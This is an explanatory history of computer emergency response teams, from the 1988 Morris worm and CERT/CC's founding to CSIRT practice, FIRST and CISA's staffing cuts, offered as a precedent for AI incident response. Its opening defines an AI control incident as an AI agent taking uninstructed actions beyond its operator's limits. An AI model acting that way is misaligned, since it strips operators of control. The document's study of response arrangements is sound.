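# Computer Emergency Response Teams as a Precedent for Standing AI Incident Response

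## The 1988 Internet worm and the first emergency response team

A computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), is a standing group that takes reports of computer security problems, works out what is happening, and puts the people who can repair a system in touch with the people who run it. The first team opened in Pittsburgh in December 1988, about five weeks after a self-copying program disrupted much of the Internet. Most countries have since set up their own.

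The arrangement now comes up in discussions of AI because the people who build, run and regulate AI systems may one day face the same situation as network managers in November 1988, when a fast-moving event hit many organisations at once and there was no agreed number to call. How useful the precedent is depends on what the first team did and on the conditions that let it start.

An incident is an event that harms a system or its users, or breaks the rules set for the system, and calls for a response. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to cause an incident, whether or not anyone has. A patch is a small change to a program that closes a vulnerability; in 1988 people also called it a "fix" or an "antidote". An AI incident is an incident in which an AI system does the harm or breaks the rules. An AI control incident is an AI incident in which an AI agent, a program that carries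 out tasks by taking actions itself, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The 1988 worm was not an AI system, but its author did lose control of it.

### What the worm did

The Internet of 1988 was a research network. It joined some 60,000 computers on more than 500 separate networks, and no one managed all of it, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a General Accounting Office review for the US Congress. Each university or laboratory looked after its own machines, often through a researcher who did the job part-time.

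On the evening of Wednesday 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. He had apparently meant it as a harmless experiment. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written by members of the MIT group that took the program apart, cites Cornell mail logs that put the release at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. *The Morris Worm*, a thirtieth-anniversary account, puts it at 8:30 p.m., from an MIT computer that Morris had broken into from Cornell. By 9 p.m. several sites had noticed something unusual. Eichin and Rochlis called the program a virus. The Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford called it a worm, the usual word for a program that spreads without human help, and that became its common name.

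The worm ran only on two makes of computer, Sun-3s and VAXes, and only where they used the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system or a relative of it. It had several ways in:

- *Sendmail*, the program that delivered electronic mail, had a debugging mode that let a sender address a message to a command instead of a person. The machine then ran whatever the message contained. Several people had told Berkeley years earlier that this mode came switched on, and later releases still shipped that way.
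- *Finger*, a service that looked up information about users, read each request into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. An overlong request of 536 bytes spilled over and overwrote the record of what the computer should do next, so that it ran the worm's instructions.
- Passwords sat in encrypted form in a file that anyone could read. The worm encrypted guesses (the user's name, the surname backwards, a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own spelling dictionary) and looked for matches.
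- Many machines accepted users from certain other machines without asking for a password at all.

However the worm got into a machine, it first planted a 99-line program, which then fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine. Spafford (1989) reports in *The Internet Worm* that the worm guessed more than half of the passwords at some sites.

The worm destroyed no files. Its harm came from a mistake in the code meant to limit its numbers. A new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running and, if so, one of the two would quit. One time in seven, it skipped the check. Only the first copy on a machine listened for new ones, so when several arrived within a few seconds of each other, all but one kept running and did not respond to later checks. On a slow machine the check timed out, so a heavy load made it fail more often, and each failure added to the load. Even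 a copy selected to quit first collected more targets and guessed more passwords. Copies accumulated until the machines could do nothing else. People noticed the worm because of this overload, and Eichin and Rochlis thought a version without the error would have gone unnoticed for longer.

Most accounts say the worm infected 6,000 of the Internet's 60,000 machines. The figure comes from Thursday night at MIT, when James Bruce, an MIT vice president, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network, spoke to a Boston television crew. They said that the Internet had 60,000 host computers, a count from an engineering meeting the month before, and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10 per cent was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet to get 6,000.

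GAO found no official count, because no one was responsible for keeping one, and pointed out that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had asked around over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. That range is also uncertain, since one report from Stanford said the worm was on most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines, which alone would exceed the lower bound. The evidence supports little more precision than "thousands of machines." The same researcher estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million, although two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, nearly all of it staff time.

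### The improvised response

Nobody was on duty for the Internet as a whole, so people phoned whomever they knew. Many called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon research agency that had funded the early network. Bill Scherlis recalled in Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* that he and Stephen Squires, both DARPA researchers, spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT. Security staff at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California woke officials around midnight, formed a team of six and kept a telephone line open to Berkeley. Cliff Stoll, at Harvard, phoned system managers on both coasts and then the operations centres of the research and military networks. His warning, *Virus on the Arpanet* (Stoll, 1988), began "I'm tired, so don't believe everything that follows" and went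 out before dawn.

Berkeley became the centre of the effort because its Computer Systems Research Group had written the software under attack and held the source code, the human-readable text of the programs, which most manufacturers kept from their customers. Berkeley's spokesman told the official post-mortem that outside experts who happened to be in town for a Unix workshop also joined in.

Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center gave the first public notice, posting a description of the attack to a mailing list with a Berkeley telephone number and two names to ask for. At 5:58 on Thursday morning, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix, which turned off sendmail's debugging mode. He also advised renaming the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program. This worked better than the patch because the worm had to compile part of itself on each new machine, whatever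 route it took to get there.

Closing the mail route did not stop the worm. Livermore patched one VAX and reconnected it to the network as a test, and the worm returned. The worm was also exploiting a flaw in finger, and knowledge of that flaw spread unevenly that day. Ed Wang at Berkeley worked it out at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, Mike Karels, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. Some ten hours later, Ron Hoffmann at MIT saw the worm coming from a machine that the sendmail patch should have protected, and reasoned that it must be using finger. The MIT group telephoned Berkeley, which confirmed it. Two other programmers found the flaw at about the same time and forwarded their discovery to Spafford and Bostic, but in the rush no one recognised it. Bostic's fix for finger went out at 10:18 p.m.

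Both groups then began translating the captured program back into readable code to learn whether it had done hidden damage or left behind anything that would activate later. MIT divided the routines among a few people, mostly members of a student computing club, and had finished most of the work by Friday morning. By Friday evening the worm was gone from most sites.

### Patches from strangers and warnings that came too late

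A system manager who received a patch by email that Thursday had little way of knowing who had sent it, because the mail system of the time did not verify senders' names. Eichin and Rochlis put the problem as a joke: "Did Keith really send the fix or was it his evil twin, Skippy?" The patch could have been a second attack, and installing it meant altering one of the most important programs on the machine.

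The worry was reasonable, because several different fixes were circulating and even the genuine ones had faults. Bostic had to post a correction five hours after his first patch because an empty command would still open the debugging mode on a patched machine. The Los Alamos laboratory had no Unix expert on site. Its staff heard contradictory accounts of the fixes, could not establish who had written them, and waited until Thursday evening for a copy of the first one. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the record of a review that a branch of the National Security Agency hosted the following week, states that users had no way to authenticate a fix or check it for malicious code.

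When people did confirm who they were dealing with, they relied on recognizing voices and knowing each other, and even that was awkward. When the MIT group called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the person who answered Bostic's phone suspected a trick. The callers offered an MIT number that he could look up in the network's public directory. He never called back, but the exchange went ahead.

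The other problem was that the warnings travelled over the network under attack. Once managers learned that the worm arrived by mail, many of them shut off their mail or disconnected from the network altogether. Eichin and Rochlis rate full isolation as simple and very effective for a single site. Shutting off mail alone did not keep the worm out, since the worm had other ways in, and sites that did so stopped hearing about the cure. Either step could also cut off other sites, because in 1988 a message often passed through several institutions' machines to reach its destination. At 3:10 on Thursday morning, MIT's Media Laboratory put up a notice saying that its mail would stay off until somebody found a way to kill the virus and to tell everyone about it "without using email". Later that morning the Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the military network and the research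 network for almost 24 hours.

The most useful early warning was delayed the most. At 3:34 on Thursday morning Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, posted an anonymous message at Morris's request. It gave three steps that would stop the spread. One was to repair a flaw in finger that no one at Berkeley or MIT would know about for hours. The message went through a relay machine that was down for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that it sat there for 20 hours and took another 6 to reach MIT, and the National Computer Security Center repeats the total of 26. But the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis print with the message show that it arrived at 5:59 on Saturday morning, a little over 50 hours after Sudduth sent it and too late to be useful. The 26-hour figure seems to come from subtracting clock times and overlooking a change of date.

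Sudduth's message might not have persuaded anyone anyway. It contained the best advice of the night, but he had forged the sender's address, so it looked like something a careful manager should ignore. The one dependable way Berkeley's programmers knew to get a message through to that mailing list quickly was to telephone a man at SRI International, a research institute in California, and ask him to move the queue along by hand.

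### The founding of CERT/CC

On Tuesday 8 November more than 75 researchers and officials met near Baltimore for the post-mortem and agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations. The first was a coordination centre that anyone could reach at any hour, if only by pager. Others were a response team with specialists lined up in advance, an emergency broadcast system over telephone lines, and a procedure for vouching for patches. The participants also conceded that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not the government, had beaten the worm, and that the government would need to keep on good terms with that network.

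Eichin and Rochlis, who had flown in for the meeting, were less enthusiastic. They had no objection to the recommendations but doubted they would work, and they noticed that no computer manufacturer had attended. They too believed the old boy network had worked well, but they thought nobody could formalise it.

Scherlis had already decided that he did not want to spend another 72 hours that way. He wrote a memo to the head of DARPA proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Make Tech Easier, a technology site, dates the memo to six days after the worm's release, which would be the day of the post-mortem. On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, who headed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed that the institute would house the team. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and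 Clarke, 2020) calls this "a handshake agreement", a phrase from an interview with Richard Pethia, the institute manager who was given the job of running the team. The team became the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC.

Slayton and Clarke date the announcement to 6 December, as does Claims Journal, though one surviving copy of the press release is dated 13 December. In the release, DARPA (1988) said that during an emergency the centre should be able to "rapidly establish communications with experts working to solve the problems", with affected users and, where appropriate, with the authorities. Between emergencies, it should help find and repair vulnerabilities, informally assess existing systems, and make users more aware of security. It should also build "a network of key points of contact" among technical experts, site managers, government officials, people in industry, senior executives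 and investigators.

DARPA wanted a list of experts because computers and networks were so varied that "no single organization can be expected to maintain an in-house expertise" equal to every threat. The experts would go on working where they were, and the team in Pittsburgh would know how to reach them. Eichin and Rochlis had doubted that cooperation based on friendship could be formalised. Even if they were right, the team could at least keep contact details current before the next emergency instead of collecting them during it.

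The first emergency call came on the night of the announcement, from a federal laboratory on the West Coast that wanted help finding out how an intruder was getting into its computers. The case took ten days. By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people at the institute who could work for the team part-time. Some of the early staff had never worked in computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer who reported to Pethia, answered the telephone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to someone with the right technical knowledge. By June 1989, when GAO published its review, the centre had a core staff of five and more than 100 outside specialists who had agreed to take calls in their own fields.

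### Why it took only five weeks

The handshake came twelve days after the worm's release, and the public announcement came thirty-four days after the release. Several conditions made this speed possible, and most of them had little to do with computers.

The Internet had perhaps half a million users by then, but the people who wrote its software and ran its main sites were few enough to know one another, and a good part of them could fit into one meeting six days after the worm. They had also just been through the same incident, so nobody needed convincing that the problem existed.

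Five federal agencies ran research networks on the Internet and none of them led the others, so negotiating a joint body might have taken months. DARPA could act alone, and it set up the team with its own money. It expected to fund the team for three to five years, until users saw the value of the service and someone else took over the funding. DARPA called the centre a prototype that other networks could copy, so it did not have to settle who would protect those networks.

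The Software Engineering Institute, which hosted the team, was an existing federally funded research centre sponsored by DARPA. It already had offices, staff and ties to both industry and the military, so Pethia could borrow people from within the institute. A new institution would have had to find premises and hire staff before it could answer calls.

The team needed no new law because it had no power over anyone. It could recommend a patch but could not make a manufacturer write one or a university install it, and its officials told GAO that they would have to earn the credibility to make people listen. Manufacturers and sites did leave flaws unpatched in 1988. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for sendmail and finger. That November and December, intruders got into several sites, including Livermore, through a third flaw, for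 which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. One site had not installed the patch on the computer that the intruders entered, and Livermore was still waiting for its manufacturer to produce one.

In June 1989, GAO recommended that a group of federal agencies set security policy for the whole Internet, including policy on how manufacturers should handle flaws. CERT/CC had been taking calls for six months by then, but the policy group did not yet exist.

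## How a response centre works and how national teams became permanent

The *Handbook for Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (West-Brown, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2003) compares a response team to a fire department. Each has a number to call in an emergency, and between emergencies it teaches people how to avoid the next one. The handbook first came out in 1998, after CERT/CC had handled cases for ten years. Mark Zajicek and Georgia Killcrece, two of the revised edition's six authors, had joined the centre in its earliest days. Zajicek answered the telephone in 1988. Killcrece was Richard Pethia's administrative assistant and, according to Slayton and Clarke, decided she could do Zajicek's job too after hearing how it worked.

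The handbook lists seventeen services that a team might offer. Some are reactive, such as issuing warnings or studying the tools an intruder has left behind. Others are preventive, such as auditing a network or watching for new kinds of attack. A third group consists of work that other departments usually do, such as training and risk analysis. Only incident handling is compulsory. West-Brown and colleagues write that a group that does not handle incidents is not a CSIRT, whatever other security work it does.

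### From a phone call to a closed case

Suppose a system administrator at a university notices late one evening that a stranger has been logging in to one of its computers with a stolen password, and calls the response team.

Who answers a response team's phone depends on the team's budget. It may be a team member on duty, a call centre operator, or a security guard with a list of home telephone numbers. A guard can wake the right person but cannot judge how serious the call is. An administrator at a British university once called CERT/CC at nine in the morning British time, which was the middle of the night in Pittsburgh. The centre paged a staff member, who helped at once and then told the caller, who was new to the job, that British universities had their own response team. That team worked the same hours as the caller and, unlike CERT/CC, could explain British law.

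The next step is triage, the sorting of reports by urgency. At DFN-CERT, the team for Germany's research network, one person at a time handled all triage. This "CERT Hotliner" read every email to the team, opened the post and answered every call, including those to colleagues' own lines. West-Brown and colleagues advise teams never to give out staff members' direct numbers, so that callers can't bypass triage. A report sent to one person can go unread, as happened in 1988 when Ed Wang emailed a colleague about his discovery about finger.

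The person at the desk acknowledges the report, checks whether it belongs to an open case, and gives it a priority and a tracking number. CERT/CC draws the numbers at random because outsiders see them and could otherwise work out how many incidents the centre was handling. The Australian team, AusCERT, first built its numbers from the date and time it opened each case. It dropped the scheme because anyone who saw a number could tell how long the team had known about the incident.

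The administrator fills in a standard form with contact details, the names and addresses of the computers involved, an account of what happened, and the relevant logs, which are the computers' own records of who connected and when. The form also includes the time zone, because without it a log entry of 10:34 is of little use to an administrator in another country who has to find out which users were logged in at that moment. Long forms discourage people from reporting, so some teams accept reports in any format and extract the details themselves.

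The analyst who takes the case then reads the logs, looking for other machines that the intruder came from or went to. Each of those machines has an owner, whose logs may point to more machines, so following the trail can take a long time. The analyst also notes the intruder's habits, such as the passwords and flaws they try and the names they give to the directories where they hide their tools. The same habits in two cases suggest one intruder or a group that shares its methods. A sudden change of habits within a case may mean that a second intruder is in the same machine.

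Small teams cannot have an expert on every system, so the Australian team, AusCERT, relied on outside specialists, as CERT/CC did. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995), a founder's account of the early years, advises building up these contacts over time and not calling the same people too often. Specialists will generally help in a real emergency, but they are less willing to give time to routine cases, and their employers may object.

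By now the team knows of other victims and must decide what to tell each of them. West-Brown and colleagues work through a case with thousands of compromised machines around the world. Trusted response teams get the parts of the logs that concern the organisations they serve. Each victim gets the entries about its own machines, with advice on preventing a repeat. The team tells the police the scale of the attack and, in general terms, how it works. It tells the press the scale, with a warning and "some comforting words". Outside experts may see all the technical detail once the team has removed anything that identifies a site.

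If the same attack could hit other organisations, the team publishes an advisory, which describes the problem and how to fix it. The advisory has to tell readers enough to check their own systems without telling attackers how to break in, and West-Brown and colleagues consider this the hardest part of making announcements. Timing is also difficult. More people may be attacked during the days it takes to check the facts, but a hasty warning may be wrong, and a team with paying customers could be sued either way. Many teams therefore send a short "heads-up" first, labelled as unconfirmed. CERT/CC at first issued only advisories and found that readers could not tell which ones were urgent. It later kept advisories for the most important problems and put the rest into notes and summaries.

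The team closes the case when nobody involved has anything new to report and everyone affected has had an answer, or when the team can do nothing more. Some cases reopen a year or more later because a site has only just looked at its logs or a prosecution has come to trial.

AusCERT found that one full-time technician could comfortably take on one new incident a day while keeping twenty others open, and that round-the-clock on-call cover needed at least three full-time people. Incidents also come in bursts, especially after somebody publishes a working method of attack. A team staffed only for an average day will therefore be short of people when most of its constituency, the people and organisations it serves, needs help.

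### Working without the power to give orders

The team gives no orders at any point in this sequence, and most teams that serve a whole country or a large network have no authority to do so. West-Brown and colleagues illustrate the different levels of authority with a serious flaw for which a patch is available. A team with full authority over its constituency can require everyone to disconnect from the network until they have installed the patch, and can cut off those who refuse. A team with shared authority takes part in the decision and can press for disconnection. A team with no authority can only explain the danger and urge people to install the patch. A network provider's team can also have indirect authority over customers who depend on the provider for their connection.

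The Australian team said that many of its early problems arose because "it had no authority to act, it just existed". It slowly won acceptance by helping sites with their problems and speaking in public as often as its travel budget allowed. It knew it had succeeded when most of the directors of university computer centres agreed to contribute money. West-Brown and colleagues report that, in their experience, a new team needs about a year before a stable group of organisations reports to it, and hardly any team reaches its whole constituency. Some services, such as tracing an intruder through other people's machines, may be impossible without authority or a contract.

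A team with legal powers can move faster once it knows what to do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which now does the work of a national CERT in the United States, can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. In December 2020 it emerged that intruders had tampered with updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. CISA ordered the agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately and to report by noon the next day that they had. It could only advise the many private companies that ran the same program.

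However, a team with the power to order fixes can order the wrong one. Sites that were slow to install Keith Bostic's faulty first patch in 1988 lost little by waiting for the corrected one, whereas a team with full authority would have put the faulty one on every machine. Such powers can also make people less willing to call the team. A company that expects a fine or an inspection has a reason to report late and disclose as little as it legally can, and a team that learns of incidents late loses much of the speed that its powers gave it. Callers have less to fear from a purely advisory team. West-Brown and colleagues also think people are less likely to sue a team that has neither authority over them nor a contract with them.

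The handbook offers experience, but no data, on how much reporting a team loses when it gains powers. It stresses that even a team with total authority has to earn the trust of the people it serves. People first report an incident because they trust the team, and authority matters later, when the team knows the remedy but some sites have not applied it.

### How the model spread

US government agencies were the first to follow CERT/CC with their own teams. They ran separate networks, with equipment and rules that CERT/CC, based in Pittsburgh, could not know in detail. In the summer of 1989, CERT/CC and the government's standards institute held a workshop, and 79 people registered. The Department of Energy, NASA and the armed forces soon had teams.

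A few months after the workshop, a second worm showed that having several teams was not enough to ensure a quick response. The worm, whose authors called themselves Worms Against Nuclear Killers, spread through DECnet, a type of network separate from the Internet. Computer scientists at different sites analysed it independently, and small errors kept them from realising that they all had the same worm. Responders later said that they could have acted sooner if they had had a way to share findings with people they trusted.

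Outside the United States, teams usually formed after an attack passed through a country's network on its way to another country's. In Denmark, two hackers tried to get into NASA computers. NASA told CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the Danish research network, the police caught the pair, and the network set up a team in the summer of 1991. Slayton and Clarke point out that CERT/CC had a practical reason to help such teams, because attacks on American networks were coming from all over the world and the centre needed somebody to call where the attacks came from.

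The Australian team had a similar origin. In 1992 a group of intruders used three universities in Brisbane as a base for attacks on government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA was paying part of the cost of Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they could not stop the attacks. They worked together to catch the intruders, then applied for a federal grant to set up a permanent team. The government turned them down late in 1992, and the universities decided to pay for the team themselves. After a month of preparation and much advice from CERT/CC, it opened on 8 March 1993 as the Security Emergency Response Team. It took the name AusCERT in April 1994, when it signed a contract with the national academic network.

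The founders had another argument, which applied to every country outside North America. Australia had the third-largest number of Internet computers in the world, and its working day barely overlapped with Pittsburgh's. Date formats also caused trouble, since 1/8/94 means 8 January to an American and 1 August to an Australian.

In Europe, the association of research networks recommended in 1992 that every member form a team, and the Dutch and German networks soon did. Japan's team, JPCERT/CC, grew out of a working group of network engineers that began meeting in 1992, and became a non-profit organisation in 1996 with money from the trade ministry. The Korean government created its team the same year. A new law to promote economic growth through the Internet established an information security agency, which included a response team for all Korean sites. Both countries deliberately copied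 the American centre.

Until 2000, most of the teams had begun with researchers or network operators and governments had followed, but that then changed. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in response to the attacks of September 2001, and in September 2003 the department set up US-CERT, in partnership with CERT/CC, as the government's centre for national cyber incidents. CISA, which Congress established in 2018, later absorbed US-CERT.

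The European Union went further and made national teams a legal duty, because its member states were very unevenly prepared and depended on companies that worked across borders. The NIS Directive of 2016 required each state to designate at least one CSIRT to cover essential sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. NIS2, which replaced it in 2022, covers more sectors and adds deadlines. An organisation with a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours to the CSIRT or to the "competent authority", the body that can inspect organisations and impose penalties. Whichever receives the warning must give a first response, where possible within another 24 hours. A state may combine the CSIRT and the authority in one body, which is convenient but may worry organisations that want help without risking an inspection.

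In poorer countries the push often came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which has assessed the readiness of more than 80 countries and set up teams in 15 of them, including Ghana, Kenya and Montenegro. The growth in national teams is recent. UNRIC's *ITU releases fourth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* reports that only about half of all countries said in the 2020 survey that they had one. Telefónica's *Cybersecurity*, a company blog post on a later edition, gives 139 countries, an increase of more than 30 per cent since 2021. ITU's *National CIRT*, a web page that was current in March 2026, gives 143 national teams worldwide ("CIRT" is the ITU's term for a CSIRT). These figures count teams regardless of their size.

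### How permanent the teams are

DARPA had meant its funding of CERT/CC to be temporary, but in 2004 the centre was still part of the same institute and the Defense Department still sponsored that institute, according to the CERT Coordination Center's course notes, *Creating and Managing Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2004). Research networks paid for the early European teams. AusCERT relied first on the universities' own funds, then on a contract, and later on subscriptions. Whoever pays for a team usually decides whom it serves, so AusCERT came to define its constituency as its subscribers. Teams abroad nevertheless kept using it as their contact for all of Australia.

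The American arrangement has been permanent in the sense that someone has been there to take incident reports since December 1988, although the national team's name, host and funder have all changed. The number of people available to respond has been much less secure, as the past two years at CISA show.

CISA's workforce fell by 29 per cent, from 3,387 employees before President Trump took office in January 2025 to 2,389 by mid-December, according to figures that CyberScoop reported from a congressional hearing. Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told lawmakers that attrition had been 7.5 per cent and that the agency had the staff it required. The lower percentage cannot include most of the departures, since his own headcount figures were close to the ones above. In Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025), one observer said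 that a disproportionate number of senior executives had left and likened the process to a "jailbreak".

A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in 2026 made matters worse and showed that a response team can lose its capacity without anyone deciding to close it. Nick Andersen, Gottumukkala's successor, told a House committee that about 60 per cent of CISA's workforce was on furlough and 1,000 posts were vacant. Six members of a team that hunts for intruders and responds to incidents resigned in one day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*.

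The clearest case of damage to response work is the departure of David Stern, who led CISA's ransomware warning programme. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the criminals who use it are often inside a network for some time before they lock anything. Since late 2022 CISA had been warning organisations during that interval. Stern resigned on 19 December 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department had told him to move to the federal disaster agency in Boston or leave. Other staff could take over the task, but the programme had depended on relationships Stern had formed, a source says in SC Media's *CISA ransomware warning program proponent departs*. West-Brown and colleagues had warned teams about this weakness in 2003 and advised them to train several people for each function and rotate them through it.

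Industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. A June letter from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) described vacancies at headquarters and a loss of confidence among state and local leaders. These complaints come from people with a stake in the matter, and the senator belongs to the opposition party. But most organisations are free to ignore CISA, so the agency can do less when they lose confidence in it.

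In March 2026 Andersen announced that CISA would hire more than 300 people, but the administration proposed in its 2027 budget to cut almost 900 more positions and over $700 million. The head of the department said in June that rebuilding the agency would take about twelve months from the Senate's confirmation of a new director, according to an August letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). The agency had not had a confirmed director since the previous administration. In October it adopted a strategy with a year-long schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

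A law like NIS2 offers some protection against this. It requires each member state to keep a team with adequate resources and enough staff to be available at all times. But national governments still set the budgets, and they have wide discretion over what counts as "adequate".

### What is known about results

There is little evidence that national teams make response faster or better. Most published figures measure how busy a team is. Utility Dive reported that Gottumukkala told Congress CISA had sorted through more than 30,000 incidents and helped more than 4,000 victims in 2025. Those totals show high demand, but not how long victims waited or how they would have fared alone. Without comparable figures for earlier years, the totals also don't show whether the staff cuts reduced the service.

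The figures for ransomware warnings come closer to measuring benefit. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that more than 4,300 warnings have been issued since late 2022 and that they may have prevented $9 billion in damage, or roughly $2 million each. That estimate depends on a guess about how many of the attacks would have gone ahead and what each would have cost, so it could be far off. It is still plausible that the warnings prevent damage, because an organisation that learns of an intruder before its files are locked gains time to act.

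In 2017 GAO examined the Homeland Security centre that housed US-CERT and found that it was carrying out its legally required functions. GAO could not determine whether the centre did so in a timely and useful way, partly because the centre had not set up ways to measure this. In August 2026 Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to study how the staff cuts had affected CISA's work. A GAO spokesperson told Greig that the office was still deciding whether and when to do the study.

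Teams could measure their performance better without new technology. A team that follows the handbook gives each case a tracking number and records every message and action in it. From those records, it could calculate the time between the first report and the first warning to other victims, and compare one year with the next. Estimating what would have happened without a team is harder, because countries with teams differ in many other ways from countries without them. The worms of 1988 and 1989 are therefore still useful evidence. During both, people who had part of the answer failed to get it to others who needed it, and a shared intake desk with current contact details deals with that delay.

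## How response teams come to trust one another

An intake desk can connect only the reports it receives, and when an attack crosses several networks, the victims call different desks. The teams behind those desks then have to compare what they know. The logs that would help another team could also help someone repeat the attack, because they show which machines the intruder entered and how. They can also embarrass a victim who called in confidence. A responder may have only a few hours to decide whether to send them to a stranger in another country.

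In October 1989, a DECnet worm known as WANK reached NASA's computers in the week the agency launched a space probe with a plutonium power supply. Analysts studying the worm kept their drafts to themselves. Two of them comparing drafts might well have realised in an afternoon that they had the same worm, but they would have had to know of each other and trust each other with unfinished work. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lost time in a similar way in July 2026 before they linked their separate investigations of one incident.

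### FIRST and its entry rules

In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a "CERT System" to coordinate their work. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, according to Slayton and Clarke, and the only foreign member was the French part of a space physics network. The name suggested that CERT/CC was in charge, while many responders expected each country or region to have its own system. In 1992 the members renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. FIRST had 21 member teams when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced it publicly in March 1993, including five from outside the United States, all of them European.

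The founders knew one another but could not expect to know everyone who would want to join, so they wrote entry rules. An existing member had to nominate each applicant, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve. The applicant had to state whom it served, how to reach it, what its policies were and how it could communicate securely.

The German research network's team joined FIRST in this way. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped to set it up, met Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC in July 1993 at a gathering of Internet engineers in Amsterdam, and again a month later at FIRST's meeting in St. Louis. Fraser soon vouched for the team. She and Kossakowski had come to trust each other in the ordinary way, by getting to know each other, and the rule let the other members rely on her judgement without having met him. Eichin and Rochlis had doubted in 1988 that anyone could formalise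 the old boy network, but FIRST did so to this limited extent.

Response teams also built trust by meeting in person. Besides the annual conference, members held smaller technical meetings closed to the public. Ken van Wyk, who organised the first of these, told Slayton and Clarke that people spoke more openly there and that everyone would go out to a local restaurant afterwards. "Trust among the people slowly gets built up," he said.

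### Tools for sharing with people one has not met

Responders who trusted each other still had to be sure who had written a message and who else could read it. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that became widely available in the early 1990s, scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it and attaches a digital signature that the recipient can check. At the 1996 FIRST conference, members held a "key signing party" to confirm face to face that each digital key belonged to the person who claimed it. By 1998 every applicant to FIRST had to supply a key. With such a signature, a system manager in 1988 could have checked that a patch came from Keith Bostic.

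Other difficulties came from not knowing what a foreign team did. In June 1998 a working group of Internet engineers, with Fraser and Kossakowski among its chairs, published RFC 2350, a standard that asks each team to state on a public web page whom it serves, which organisation it belongs to, what authority it has, which kinds of incident it handles and how to send it a confidential message. A responder who has traced an intruder to an unfamiliar network can then find the right team and learn what to expect of it before contacting it.

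The Traffic Light Protocol deals with what recipients may do with a message once they have it. A British government security centre devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST has published the common definition since 2016. The sender marks the message with one of these labels:

- *Red*: only the people who received it directly may know, for example those in the room.
- *Amber*: recipients may tell colleagues and clients who need the information to protect themselves. A stricter version keeps it within the recipient's own organisation.
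- *Green*: recipients may pass it around their professional community, but not post it publicly.
- *Clear*: anyone may have it.

The colour labels have no legal force, but a recipient who leaks an amber message risks being left out the next time. Among people who expect to need one another again, that risk is often enough to prevent leaks. Labelling a message also takes only a second, whereas agreeing a confidentiality contract would take days.

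Teams found it harder to agree on how to describe an incident than on how to protect the description. Milder forms of the confusion over WANK kept recurring because teams had no common vocabulary and could report the same problem without realising it. From 2000 a European group worked on IODEF, a standard format that computers could process. As more people contributed, the format gained more options. Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch research network's team, complained that "I could define my mother-in-law using IODEF." Nine partners who tried to use it first had to agree on how to fill it in. They succeeded, and partly automated their exchanges, but the wider European community eventually lost interest. Slayton and Clarke conclude that most data sharing remained slow and took place between partners who already trusted each other.

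### Melissa, EuroCERT and the turn to regions

On 26 March 1999 the Melissa virus began mailing itself to people in its victims' address books, and it spread around the world faster than any virus before it. CERT/CC took calls from places as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand, and many teams republished its advisory. FIRST asked its members how Melissa had affected them. It took almost four days from the first report of the virus to collect the answers and summarize the situation worldwide.

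The delay came partly from slow procedures and partly from having no one to ask. Kossakowski recalled that "most of the global map was blank." Of FIRST's 59 members in September 1996, 42 were American and 13 European. The first teams from Japan and Korea joined only in 1998, followed by the first from South America in 2002 and from Africa in 2010.

Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC and Kossakowski drew a lesson from Melissa in a draft report they presented to FIRST that June. They wanted a worldwide system but thought it unlikely that any one organisation could win every nation's trust, so they proposed that teams coordinate at several levels, from the local to the global.

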